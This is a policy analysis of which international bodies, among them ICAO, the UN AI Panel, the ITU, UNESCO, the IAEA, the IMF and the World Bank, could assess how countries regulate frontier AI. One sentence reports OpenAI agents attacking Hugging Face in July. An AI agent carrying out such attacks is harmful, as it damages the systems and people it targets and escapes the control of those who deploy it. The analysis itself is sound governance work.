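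The first audits covered pilots' licences, airline operations and the airworthiness of aircraft. In 2005 ICAO extended them to most of its other safety rules, including those on airports, air traffic control and accident investigation. Since 2013 it has monitored countries continuously. Governments update information about their own compliance, and ICAO chooses which countries to visit partly based on risk.

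### What the auditors grade, and who acts on it

The auditors examine the regulator, not the airlines. They work through several hundred published questions, for example whether the law lets inspectors board any aircraft, whether the regulator employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether it makes airlines fix the faults they find. Each answer is either satisfactory or not, and the country's score is a simple percentage:

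Effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100

A country with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 applicable questions scores 70 percent, which is close to the world average. ICAO publishes the scores, so anyone can use them to rank countries. The Basel Committee tries to discourage people from ranking countries by its own grades.

A percentage can hide one dangerous gap among hundreds of good answers, so ICAO treats the worst failures separately. It declares a "significant safety concern" when a regulator lets an airline or other operator keep its licence without meeting the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk. The government has about two weeks to respond. If it does not resolve the problem, ICAO informs all other members, and the public after a further 90 days.

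Thailand went through this process in 2015. Auditors who visited in January found that its regulator had not properly checked airlines before licensing them. ICAO notified its members in March, and within days Japan and South Korea were blocking new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO issued the public warning in June. In December the FAA lowered Thailand's rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. By then Thailand had replaced its aviation regulator, and it later re-examined its airlines' licences with help from British experts. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

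Thailand took about a decade to pass the banking law it had discussed with the IMF in 1997, but it replaced its aviation regulator within nine months. Its military government could change laws by decree in 2015, which partly explains the speed. But the threat to the country's airlines and tourism was also immediate, and it came from other governments. Foreign regulators trusted ICAO's finding and decided whose planes could land, since ICAO cannot ground aircraft itself. The European Union similarly restricts access through its list of banned airlines, which often covers every airline licensed in a particular country.

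In aviation, as in banking, a good score does not guarantee good decisions. The United States had one of the higher scores when the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has two new bodies devoted to AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The text gives neither body any power to assess a government.

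The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and write one main report a year, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days and ends with a summary by its two chairs. Both bodies cover only non-military AI and must rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions.

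Governments agreed on the resolution but not on the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, according to *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

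The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Counts of the countries present range from 163, in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, to nearly 170. Either figure is more than four times the number of countries in the FATF. The governments negotiated no commitments. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN office for digital technology (ODET), reports that the chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation.

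None of the four is specific enough to grade. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by legal scholars published by EJIL: Talk!, found less agreement in the governments' statements than the chairs did. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. The most common theme the analysis found was access to the technology. In the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Few of these governments would probably volunteer for an assessment programme that offered only inspections, but many might if it came with computing power or training.

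The Panel can work quickly on a narrow subject. By the time the General Assembly opened in September, the Panel had published a brief on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A standard-setter could use such briefs to decide what a rule on incident reporting should cover. But the Panel has no right to demand a company's records or a regulator's files, and a government loses nothing by ignoring it.

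The next chance to change this comes in 2027. The second Dialogue takes place in New York in May, and its chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will inform a review of the UN's wider digital agreement in the Assembly session that begins that September. During that session, the Assembly may also decide whether and how the Panel and Dialogue continue. It could then ask another body to draw up a method for assessing countries, although the present terms don't require it to consider this.

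### The International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) was founded in 1865 and has 194 member states, plus hundreds of companies and universities as non-voting members. It allocates radio frequencies under a treaty and writes technical standards, which are voluntary unless a country puts them into law. Its members have asked it to work on AI where it relates to telecommunications, and it has written standards for tasks such as labeling and tracing AI-generated images.

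The ITU often brings governments together on AI. In July 2025, a year before the Global Dialogue, it organised a meeting with 53 UN entities, summarised in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). In July 2026 the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, helped launch a commission of more than 40 leaders from governments and companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the commission's mandate as practical rather than regulatory. The commission is meant to widen access to AI and build trust, and it has no members from civil society or universities.

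The ITU has more relevant experience in cybersecurity. Its Global Cybersecurity Index rates countries on their laws, technical defences, institutions, training and international cooperation. Governments fill in a questionnaire and attach evidence, and ITU staff check the answers. The 2024 edition sorted 194 countries into five tiers. With fairly little extra work, the ITU could add questions about AI incidents to the questionnaire, such as whether a country has a reporting law and an authority that receives the reports.

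But a questionnaire mostly shows which rules a country has written down. ITU staff do not read a regulator's confidential files to see how it acted on a report, as FSAP assessors can. A government can also decline to answer, and a low tier has no effect on its trade or borrowing. The ITU would therefore be more useful for a first survey of national rules than for grading how well regulators enforce them.

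### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is the only candidate that already assesses countries specifically on AI. In November 2021 its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It is not binding, but members are supposed to report on what they have done to carry it out. To help them, UNESCO published a Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023, and dozens of governments have since used it.

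The method covers five areas: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. A government asks for the assessment, and a local expert or research team carries it out with UNESCO's support. They collect statistics, study laws and interview officials. The published country report contains recommendations but no pass mark.

Chile was one of the first countries to finish. It updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its Congress in 2024. As happens with many FSAPs, the government had wanted to act before the assessors arrived.

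UNESCO's readiness assessment meets the conditions on method and help better than anything at the ITU or the new UN bodies. However, it covers whether a country has a data protection law, enough engineers and reliable electricity, not whether its regulator could handle a dangerous model or stolen model weights. UNESCO could add a section on frontier AI, but it would need different experts to apply it, and members would have to agree on what counts as good practice. UNESCO also has no right to assess a member that does not ask, and many of the countries with advanced AI developers have little need of its advice.

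### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the strongest powers of the candidates. Under its Statute, in force since 1957, it promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Almost all states without nuclear weapons have accepted its inspections through a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors count and measure material, install cameras and seals, and compare the results with the country's declarations. If a country breaks its obligations, the IAEA's Board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

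The IAEA also runs a less famous programme that is more like an FSAP. Since 2006, teams of regulators from other countries have reviewed national nuclear regulators against the IAEA's safety standards, but only on request. They look at the regulator's independence, staff and inspections, and a second team usually visits a few years later to see what has changed. These safety reviews are probably the better model for AI, because most proposals would have an international body assess regulators and leave those regulators to inspect companies.

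The Statute limits the IAEA to atomic energy, so it could not take on AI without an amendment or a new treaty. Its inspectors' skills would not transfer easily either. They can weigh uranium and check the accounts to see whether any is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Large data centres are easier to find and count, so some proposals call for inspecting them. Even then, a firm legal right to inspect does not guarantee access. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

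### The 2023 proposals

Two papers from the summer of 2023 set out most of the ideas that people still discuss. Both came before the first international AI safety summit and before the EU passed its AI Act.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible institutions:

- a commission that builds scientific agreement on AI's risks and benefits
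- an organisation that sets safety standards, helps countries apply them and perhaps monitors compliance
- a partnership that gives more countries access to advanced AI
- a joint project for research on AI safety

The UN's Panel is close to the first of these. The second would be an assessor, and nobody has created it. Ho and colleagues ranked ways of monitoring by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is for governments to report on themselves. In the middle, an outside body checks national regulations and sometimes their enforcement, as ICAO and the FATF do. The most intrusive is for inspectors to visit data centres. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

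Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out the middle option in detail. They proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries, not companies or models. The steps would be roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI outside the military and intelligence services.
2. Each country passes laws to meet them, and its own regulator licenses and inspects its developers.
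3. The organisation examines the country's rules and oversight and decides whether to certify it.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that rely on such AI in their supply chain. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

The fourth step is meant to add a penalty for refusal, which most UN assessments lack. Trager and colleagues would strengthen it by eventually requiring countries to enforce the trade bans as a condition of certification, so a government that failed to punish outsiders could lose its own certificate. Each country is normally tempted to leave enforcement to others, but under this rule countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans.

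The plan was also meant to be acceptable to countries with very different AI industries. A country with advanced developers would deal with them through its own regulator, so foreign inspectors would have less chance to learn trade secrets. A country without the staff to monitor companies could ask the organisation to do it.

Aviation shows why a plan like this could work and where it is weakest. ICAO does not certify countries, although Ho and colleagues wrote that states bar flights from countries without "ICAO-certification". It publishes audit results, and each government decides what to do about them. This looser arrangement is easier to set up than the one Trager and colleagues proposed, because governments don't have to agree on a common penalty. But the use of an AI model is harder to detect than an aircraft landing. A customs officer cannot easily tell whether someone designed an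 imported car part with a model from an uncertified country, and people can use a foreign model over the internet or download its weights without any goods crossing a border.

The trade ban would also be hardest to use against major AI producers, where it would matter most. Certified countries would lose little if they stopped buying AI products from a small uncertified economy. But if the United States stayed out, a ban would make them give up many of the models and much of the software their own companies use. The FAA could pressure Thailand in 2015 because Thai airlines depended more on American and Asian airports than those airports did on them.

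### Proposals and replies from 2025 and 2026

Later proposals focus more on powerful models and the companies that train them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers using more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. This would partly solve the staffing problem, because the institutes already test models. But an institute that can stop a company's work has far more power than an FSAP assessor, so governments would be more reluctant to accept it.

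On 23 September 2026, the same month as the 20-country appeal for a standard-setting institution, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Council to support international cooperation. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, replied that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to Anews' *‘US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He said each country should regulate AI for its own people.

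China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, now existed in Shanghai and was open to more members, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. The organization could eventually compete with the UN bodies to be the assessor, but governments that distrust China would be unlikely to accept its grades.

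### Slow agreement and too few experts

Stokel-Walker reported that Annalena Baerbock, who presided over the General Assembly until September 2026, conceded in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". The UN's record supports her. In September 2024, world leaders decided to create the Panel. The Assembly took 11 months to settle its terms and almost six more to appoint its members. The Panel's first report came out about 21 months after the decision, and leading AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

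The best reply is that an assessor does not need unanimity or a finished global framework. ICAO's Council can adopt a standard with the votes of two-thirds of its members. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Baerbock herself said groups of countries could go ahead without waiting for all 193. Trager and colleagues also suggested starting with a small group and expanding it. That would speed up agreement but recreate the problem of the Basel Committee and the FATF, and Ho and colleagues warned that a small group may find it harder to enlist other countries later. One compromise would be to let a small group draft the standard and have the wider membership vote on it before any assessment begins.

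The shortage of experts is a more immediate problem. The Panel's members have other jobs, and the UN agencies cannot match what AI companies pay. Many governments would also struggle to prepare for an assessment. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the Panel, said in Geneva that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*).

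ICAO and the IAEA deal with this partly by borrowing inspectors and regulators from member countries. An AI assessor could borrow staff from national safety institutes too. It would also need fewer model specialists than a national regulator, because it would mainly check whether the regulator did its job. But experts to borrow were hard to find for the anti-money-laundering pilot of 2002–03. Only a few countries have AI safety institutes, so the same few would supply most of the assessors. A proposed UN fund for AI might pay for other countries to learn, but in July Baerbock thought it was too early to discuss the fund's size.

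### American opposition and Chinese support

The American position has hardly changed over the past year. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026 he complained in New Delhi that forums such as the Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*.

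The United States has also been leaving UN bodies. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and its withdrawal from UNESCO is due to take effect on 31 December. In January President Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from 66 other international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the UN had in mind as a model for its AI panel. After the end of the year, UNESCO will not even have a claim to American cooperation with its readiness assessments.

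Supporters of a UN role can point out that ICAO, the ITU and the IAEA were not among the 66. The United States has stayed in organisations whose technical work serves its own airlines, companies and security, and it uses ICAO's standards to judge other countries. Assessing national rules would also fit part of what Kratsios asked for, since each legislature would still write its own law. He would probably object to foreigners assessing those laws. But an agreement limited to incident reporting might be easier to defend in Washington, because American agencies also need to hear about attacks that start abroad.

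A scheme could begin without the United States, as the FSAP did, and still help other countries set up reporting systems and protect their data centres. But it would leave out the government with authority over most of the leading developers, much as the early FSAP left out the country where the financial crisis began.

China is more likely to support a UN role in general than to agree to the details. Fu told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a greater voice. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. These positions do not commit China to opening its regulators' files or its data centres to foreign assessors. Fu also spoke against exclusive groups of countries and defended each state's right to choose its own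 technology, and a Chinese official could cite that right to resist inspection.

China's record elsewhere gives some reason for optimism that it would accept AI assessments. It accepts ICAO's audits and has had three rounds of FSAPs since 2009. In both cases, it knew that other large countries faced the same examination. If the United States refuses AI assessments, China will have an easy reason to refuse them as well.

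### Results of the six-part test

The first four rows of the table apply the test to frontier AI. The last shows how ICAO does in aviation.

| | Recognises an outside standard | Legal right to assess | Method and assessors | Confidential information | Cost of refusal | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No, the Panel reviews research | No | None | Little so far, with a fund proposed |
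| ITU | Not for frontier AI | No | A questionnaire on cybersecurity that it could extend | Only what governments submit | None | Some training |
| UNESCO | No, it uses its own recommendation on ethics | No, only on request | Yes, but for general readiness | Only what governments share | None | Yes |
| IAEA | No | Only for nuclear energy | Only for nuclear energy | Only for nuclear energy | None for AI | Only for nuclear energy |
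| ICAO, in aviation | Not needed, as members adopt its standards | Yes, for all members | Yes | Yes, including regulators' files | Other countries may restrict flights | Yes |

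## Whether the IMF and World Bank could assess AI standards themselves

The IMF and World Bank have much of what the UN bodies lack: trained assessors, access to supervisors' confidential files, and money to lend. Both already work on AI, but mostly on its economic effects and the dangers it poses to banks, and neither grades countries on how well they control frontier AI.

### What they already do on AI

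In 2024 the IMF introduced an AI Preparedness Index, which rates 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation. The regulation score mainly reflects how well a country's laws suit digital business and how effective its government is, rather than its rules on AI. Staff compile the index from existing data without visiting the countries. The United States scores near the top because it is well placed to use AI, and a country with no law on dangerous models could score equally well.

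The World Bank's digital economy assessments, which began in Africa, cover broadband, government platforms, digital payments, businesses and skills. They help the Bank and governments decide what to invest in. Like UNESCO's readiness assessments, they examine whether a country can benefit from the technology.

Article IV reviews treat AI in a similar way. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the IMF's 2026 review of Saudi Arabia praised the country's adoption of AI in public services, health care, education and finance. In one of the IMF's October 2026 scenarios, a sharp fall in AI investment cuts global output by 1.1 percent and American output by 1.8 percent by 2028, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

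The FSAP's work on cyberattacks is closer to AI safety. For *Euro Area* (2025), IMF staff reviewed how the European Central Bank supervises cyber risk at the largest banks and how the euro area's central banks oversee the payment and settlement systems they run. AI makes this work more pressing. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that AI speeds up the discovery of software weaknesses and could let attackers exploit more of them.

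Finance ministers that spring had the example of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had given a limited group access to it, and American officials called an emergency meeting with senior bankers, according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats*. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said that the monetary system could not be protected against "massive cyber risks" and asked for more attention to guardrails.

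### A narrow assessment and a broad one

The IMF could extend this work with a narrow assessment of whether financial supervisors control the risks that AI creates for banks, insurers and markets. Or it could make a broad assessment of how a government oversees the development of frontier AI, for example whether its regulator tests models and acts on incident reports.

AML/CFT became a permanent part of the IMF's work in four steps between 2001 and 2004, and each step would be harder to repeat for the broad version.

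| Step | AI in banks and markets | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that the subject is relevant | Already accepted for cyber risk | Arguable, and strongest for countries with leading developers |
| Agreeing on a method | Add guidance to the Basel Core Principles | No standard for governments to start from |
| Running a pilot | Possible within an FSAP | Possible with volunteers and borrowed experts |
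| Making it permanent | Modest cost | New money, new staff and broad support from shareholders |

### Is frontier AI relevant to the IMF's mandate?

The IMF takes up a new subject if it is "macrocritical", meaning relevant to the whole economy. It applied much the same test to money laundering. The size of the AI industry is a reason to watch share prices and debts, but a weaker reason to inspect how a government tests models. Supporters of a broad assessment could cite the IMF's own figures on AI investment, but the October scenario is about investors losing money, which could happen even if every model were perfectly safe.

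Harm to other countries is a better argument. The IMF's 2012 Integrated Surveillance Decision requires it to look at how a member's domestic policies affect others, as the Atlantic Council explains. If poor oversight in one country let AI agents disable banks in another, the IMF would have good grounds to raise the matter in the first country's Article IV review. That harm would be easier to trace than the economic damage from money laundering.

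This argument has no obvious limit. Pandemics are macrocritical too, as 2020 showed, but the IMF estimates their economic damage and leaves the safety of biological laboratories to specialists. It could likewise estimate the economic damage from AI and leave AI safety to specialists.

Lack of expertise is probably a bigger obstacle for the IMF than the law. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2024), Georgieva welcomed the evaluators' finding that the IMF had applied its mandate consistently with its legal framework in its work on climate, digital issues, governance, gender and social spending. But when the Board discussed advice on public spending in December 2025, directors generally wanted more cooperation with other institutions in areas where the IMF had little expertise, according to the Board's summary.

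### Method, pilot and permanence

A narrow assessment could use an existing standard. The 2024 Core Principles include one on operational risk and resilience, under which assessors already look at cyberattacks and outside suppliers. Assessors could also ask whether the supervisor checks how banks test AI tools, how fast banks repair newly found software flaws, and what would happen if many banks relied on one model and it failed. The FSB's chair raised similar concerns in August 2026, telling G20 finance ministers that banks and their technology suppliers should prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster patching, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

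Staff could ask these questions during the stability assessments that are compulsory for 47 jurisdictions, including the United States and China. No UN body has a comparable right to question American officials about AI.

The narrow version might reach some AI developers. The EU and Britain have given financial authorities powers over technology companies on which many banks depend. If an AI developer became one of these companies, IMF assessors could ask how well the authorities oversaw it. But the assessors would be interested in whether the service was secure and reliable for banks, and a model could be both and still help someone make a weapon.

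The IMF would need an AI standard before it could carry out a broad assessment. In 2002 it negotiated with the FATF over how to apply 40 existing recommendations. AI regulators have no comparable set of recommendations, so the IMF has nobody to negotiate with. It could write its own standard, as it did for fiscal transparency, but it wrote that code after decades of advising governments on budgets.

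A pilot would be the easiest step. A country with an AI safety institute, such as Britain, could volunteer and lend some of its experts. The IMF often begins work on a new subject with pilots, an approach it calls "learning by doing". But the IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations from the IEO Evaluation* (2025) reports that its evaluators have warned about the time this takes. AML/CFT took three years, and an AI assessment method designed at the start of such a period could be badly out of date by the end.

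Permanent status would require extra funding, which the IMF has been reluctant to provide. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF’s Mandate* (2024), the IMF's budget was flat in real terms from 2003 to 2023, and it covered newer subjects by moving resources, finding savings and having staff work overtime. Like the UN agencies, the IMF would struggle to match AI companies' pay. The politics have also reversed since 2001, when the United States wanted international institutions to do more about terrorist financing.

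### What happened when the IMF took up climate

Climate is the best recent example of the IMF taking up a subject that its largest shareholder came to oppose. The IMF adopted a climate strategy in 2021 and then created the Resilience and Sustainability Facility, which gives countries long-term loans for reforms on climate and similar problems. A country can use the facility only if it also has a regular IMF programme.

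The Independent Evaluation Office published its assessment of the IMF's work on climate in June 2026. Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* summarizes the main findings. Article IV reports did not systematically estimate how much money countries needed for climate measures or include those needs in government debt forecasts. In lending, the evaluators found "limited and uneven integration" of climate outside the special facility. They recommended strengthening the facility and explaining more clearly when climate matters to an economy.

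In response to the evaluation, most of the IMF's directors wanted continued support for its climate work, while a few asked whether that work had crowded out the IMF's main tasks. The US Treasury had already called for the IMF to drop it. Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, broadly supported the recommendations but thought climate belonged in a loan programme "only when instrumental to program success". Recourse, a campaign group, complained that the evaluators had not gone far enough, since some IMF programmes relied on fossil fuel extraction.

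The climate work survived because the United States cannot by itself veto a subject. The Board could in principle also approve an AI pilot that the United States opposed. But after five years of climate work, what staff covered still varied greatly from country to country. The work was most developed in the facility, which had its own money, and there is no such facility for AI.

AI would also have fewer supporters among borrowers than climate does. Many countries that borrow from the IMF suffer from storms and droughts, so their governments have reason to want help with climate. A finance minister in Ghana may want computing power or protection against cyberattacks, but has much less reason to want the IMF to examine how AI developers in California are regulated.

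### The disagreement over a name

A ministerial committee sets the general direction of the IMF's work. It meets twice a year, normally acts by consensus and does not vote, according to the IMF's *Documents Related to the Fifty-Third Meeting*. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the committee failed for the eighth time to issue a joint communiqué. Its chairman, the Saudi finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, issued a statement in his own name instead, though members had agreed on the main text.

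In that text, published by the IMF, members promised to strengthen "surveillance of systemic risks stemming from artificial intelligence". Việt Báo's *IMF cảnh báo một loạt rủi ro cho kinh tế toàn cầu* reports that the committee used similar words in October 2025, so the wording was not a response to Mythos. The passage concerns financial stability, so it fits the narrow assessment well but gives little support to the broad one.

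At the next meeting, in Bangkok in October 2026, the United States pressed the other members to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. According to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*, the final statement instead referred to "advanced intelligence technologies", whose uncertain impact could make economies and financial systems more vulnerable. Al-Jadaan said all members had agreed to the wording.

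In Arab News' *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power*, the economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar counts five uses of the new term, one of which he describes as a formal mandate for the IMF to analyse the technologies and give advice. His conclusion that international institutions have chosen to regulate AI seems too strong. The committee asked for analysis and recommendations, and an institution can produce both without assessing any government. Still, the United States accepted a text that treats AI as a source of economic risk and gives the IMF work to do on it, so it seems to object much more to international control than to economic analysis.

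The Comprehensive Surveillance Review could turn this general request into instructions for staff. Under the IMF's 2025 plan, the review was to set principles for how deeply and how often staff should cover newer subjects. The options ranged from noting that a subject matters to the economy and leaving detailed work to other institutions, to treating it like budgets or exchange rates. The Bretton Woods Committee listed AI among the emerging subjects in its guide to the review. Press accounts of the October statement mention no result of the review.

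### What a loan could require

In 1997, loans did more than assessments to make reluctant governments act, but they reach few of the countries that matter for frontier AI. In the year to April 2026, the IMF completed 138 country reviews and provided $40 billion in financing to 18 countries, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026). Neither the United States nor China has borrowed from the IMF for decades. A loan condition that required testing frontier models would therefore apply mostly to governments with no such models to test.

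Even for borrowers, the IMF's guidelines allow a condition only if it is critical to the programme. A new rule on cyber risk in banks could meet this test in a country with a fragile financial system, but a register of data centre customers usually could not, because it would not improve the country's budget or foreign currency reserves.

The IMF can influence data centres on economic grounds. In May 2025 Pakistan, which had an IMF programme, set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. Pakistani officials later said that the IMF had not agreed to a plan for cheaper power for these users. The IMF was concerned about subsidies and distorted prices, not the safety of the AI.

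The World Bank could do more than the IMF because it also finances individual projects. It already attaches environmental and social rules to them, and a borrower normally has to report a serious accident within 48 hours of learning of it. Similar rules for a data centre could require the operator to identify its largest customers, protect any model weights it stores, and report AI incidents to a national authority. The Bank could also use a policy loan to reward a government for passing an incident-reporting law, which would be useful even in a country with no AI developers.

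The main limit is the World Bank's small share of the money invested in AI. Its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), agreed in 2025 to lend $100 million to Raxio, a company that builds data centres in Africa. WAM's *IMF says AI could transform economic policy, posing new opportunities and risks* (2026) cites estimates that private investment in AI could exceed $2 trillion worldwide in 2026, which is 20,000 times the size of that loan. An operator that disliked the Bank's rules could often borrow elsewhere, especially for the largest centres, where companies train frontier models.

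But private lenders might copy the rules. In 2003 a group of commercial banks began applying the IFC's environmental and social policies to their own project loans, under the name Equator Principles. More than 100 banks later joined, so the policies spread well beyond projects the IFC financed, though four large American banks left in 2024. Lenders would have less reason to adopt AI rules unless poor security threatened their repayment. It can, because a data centre that fails to protect a customer's model weights may lose that customer.
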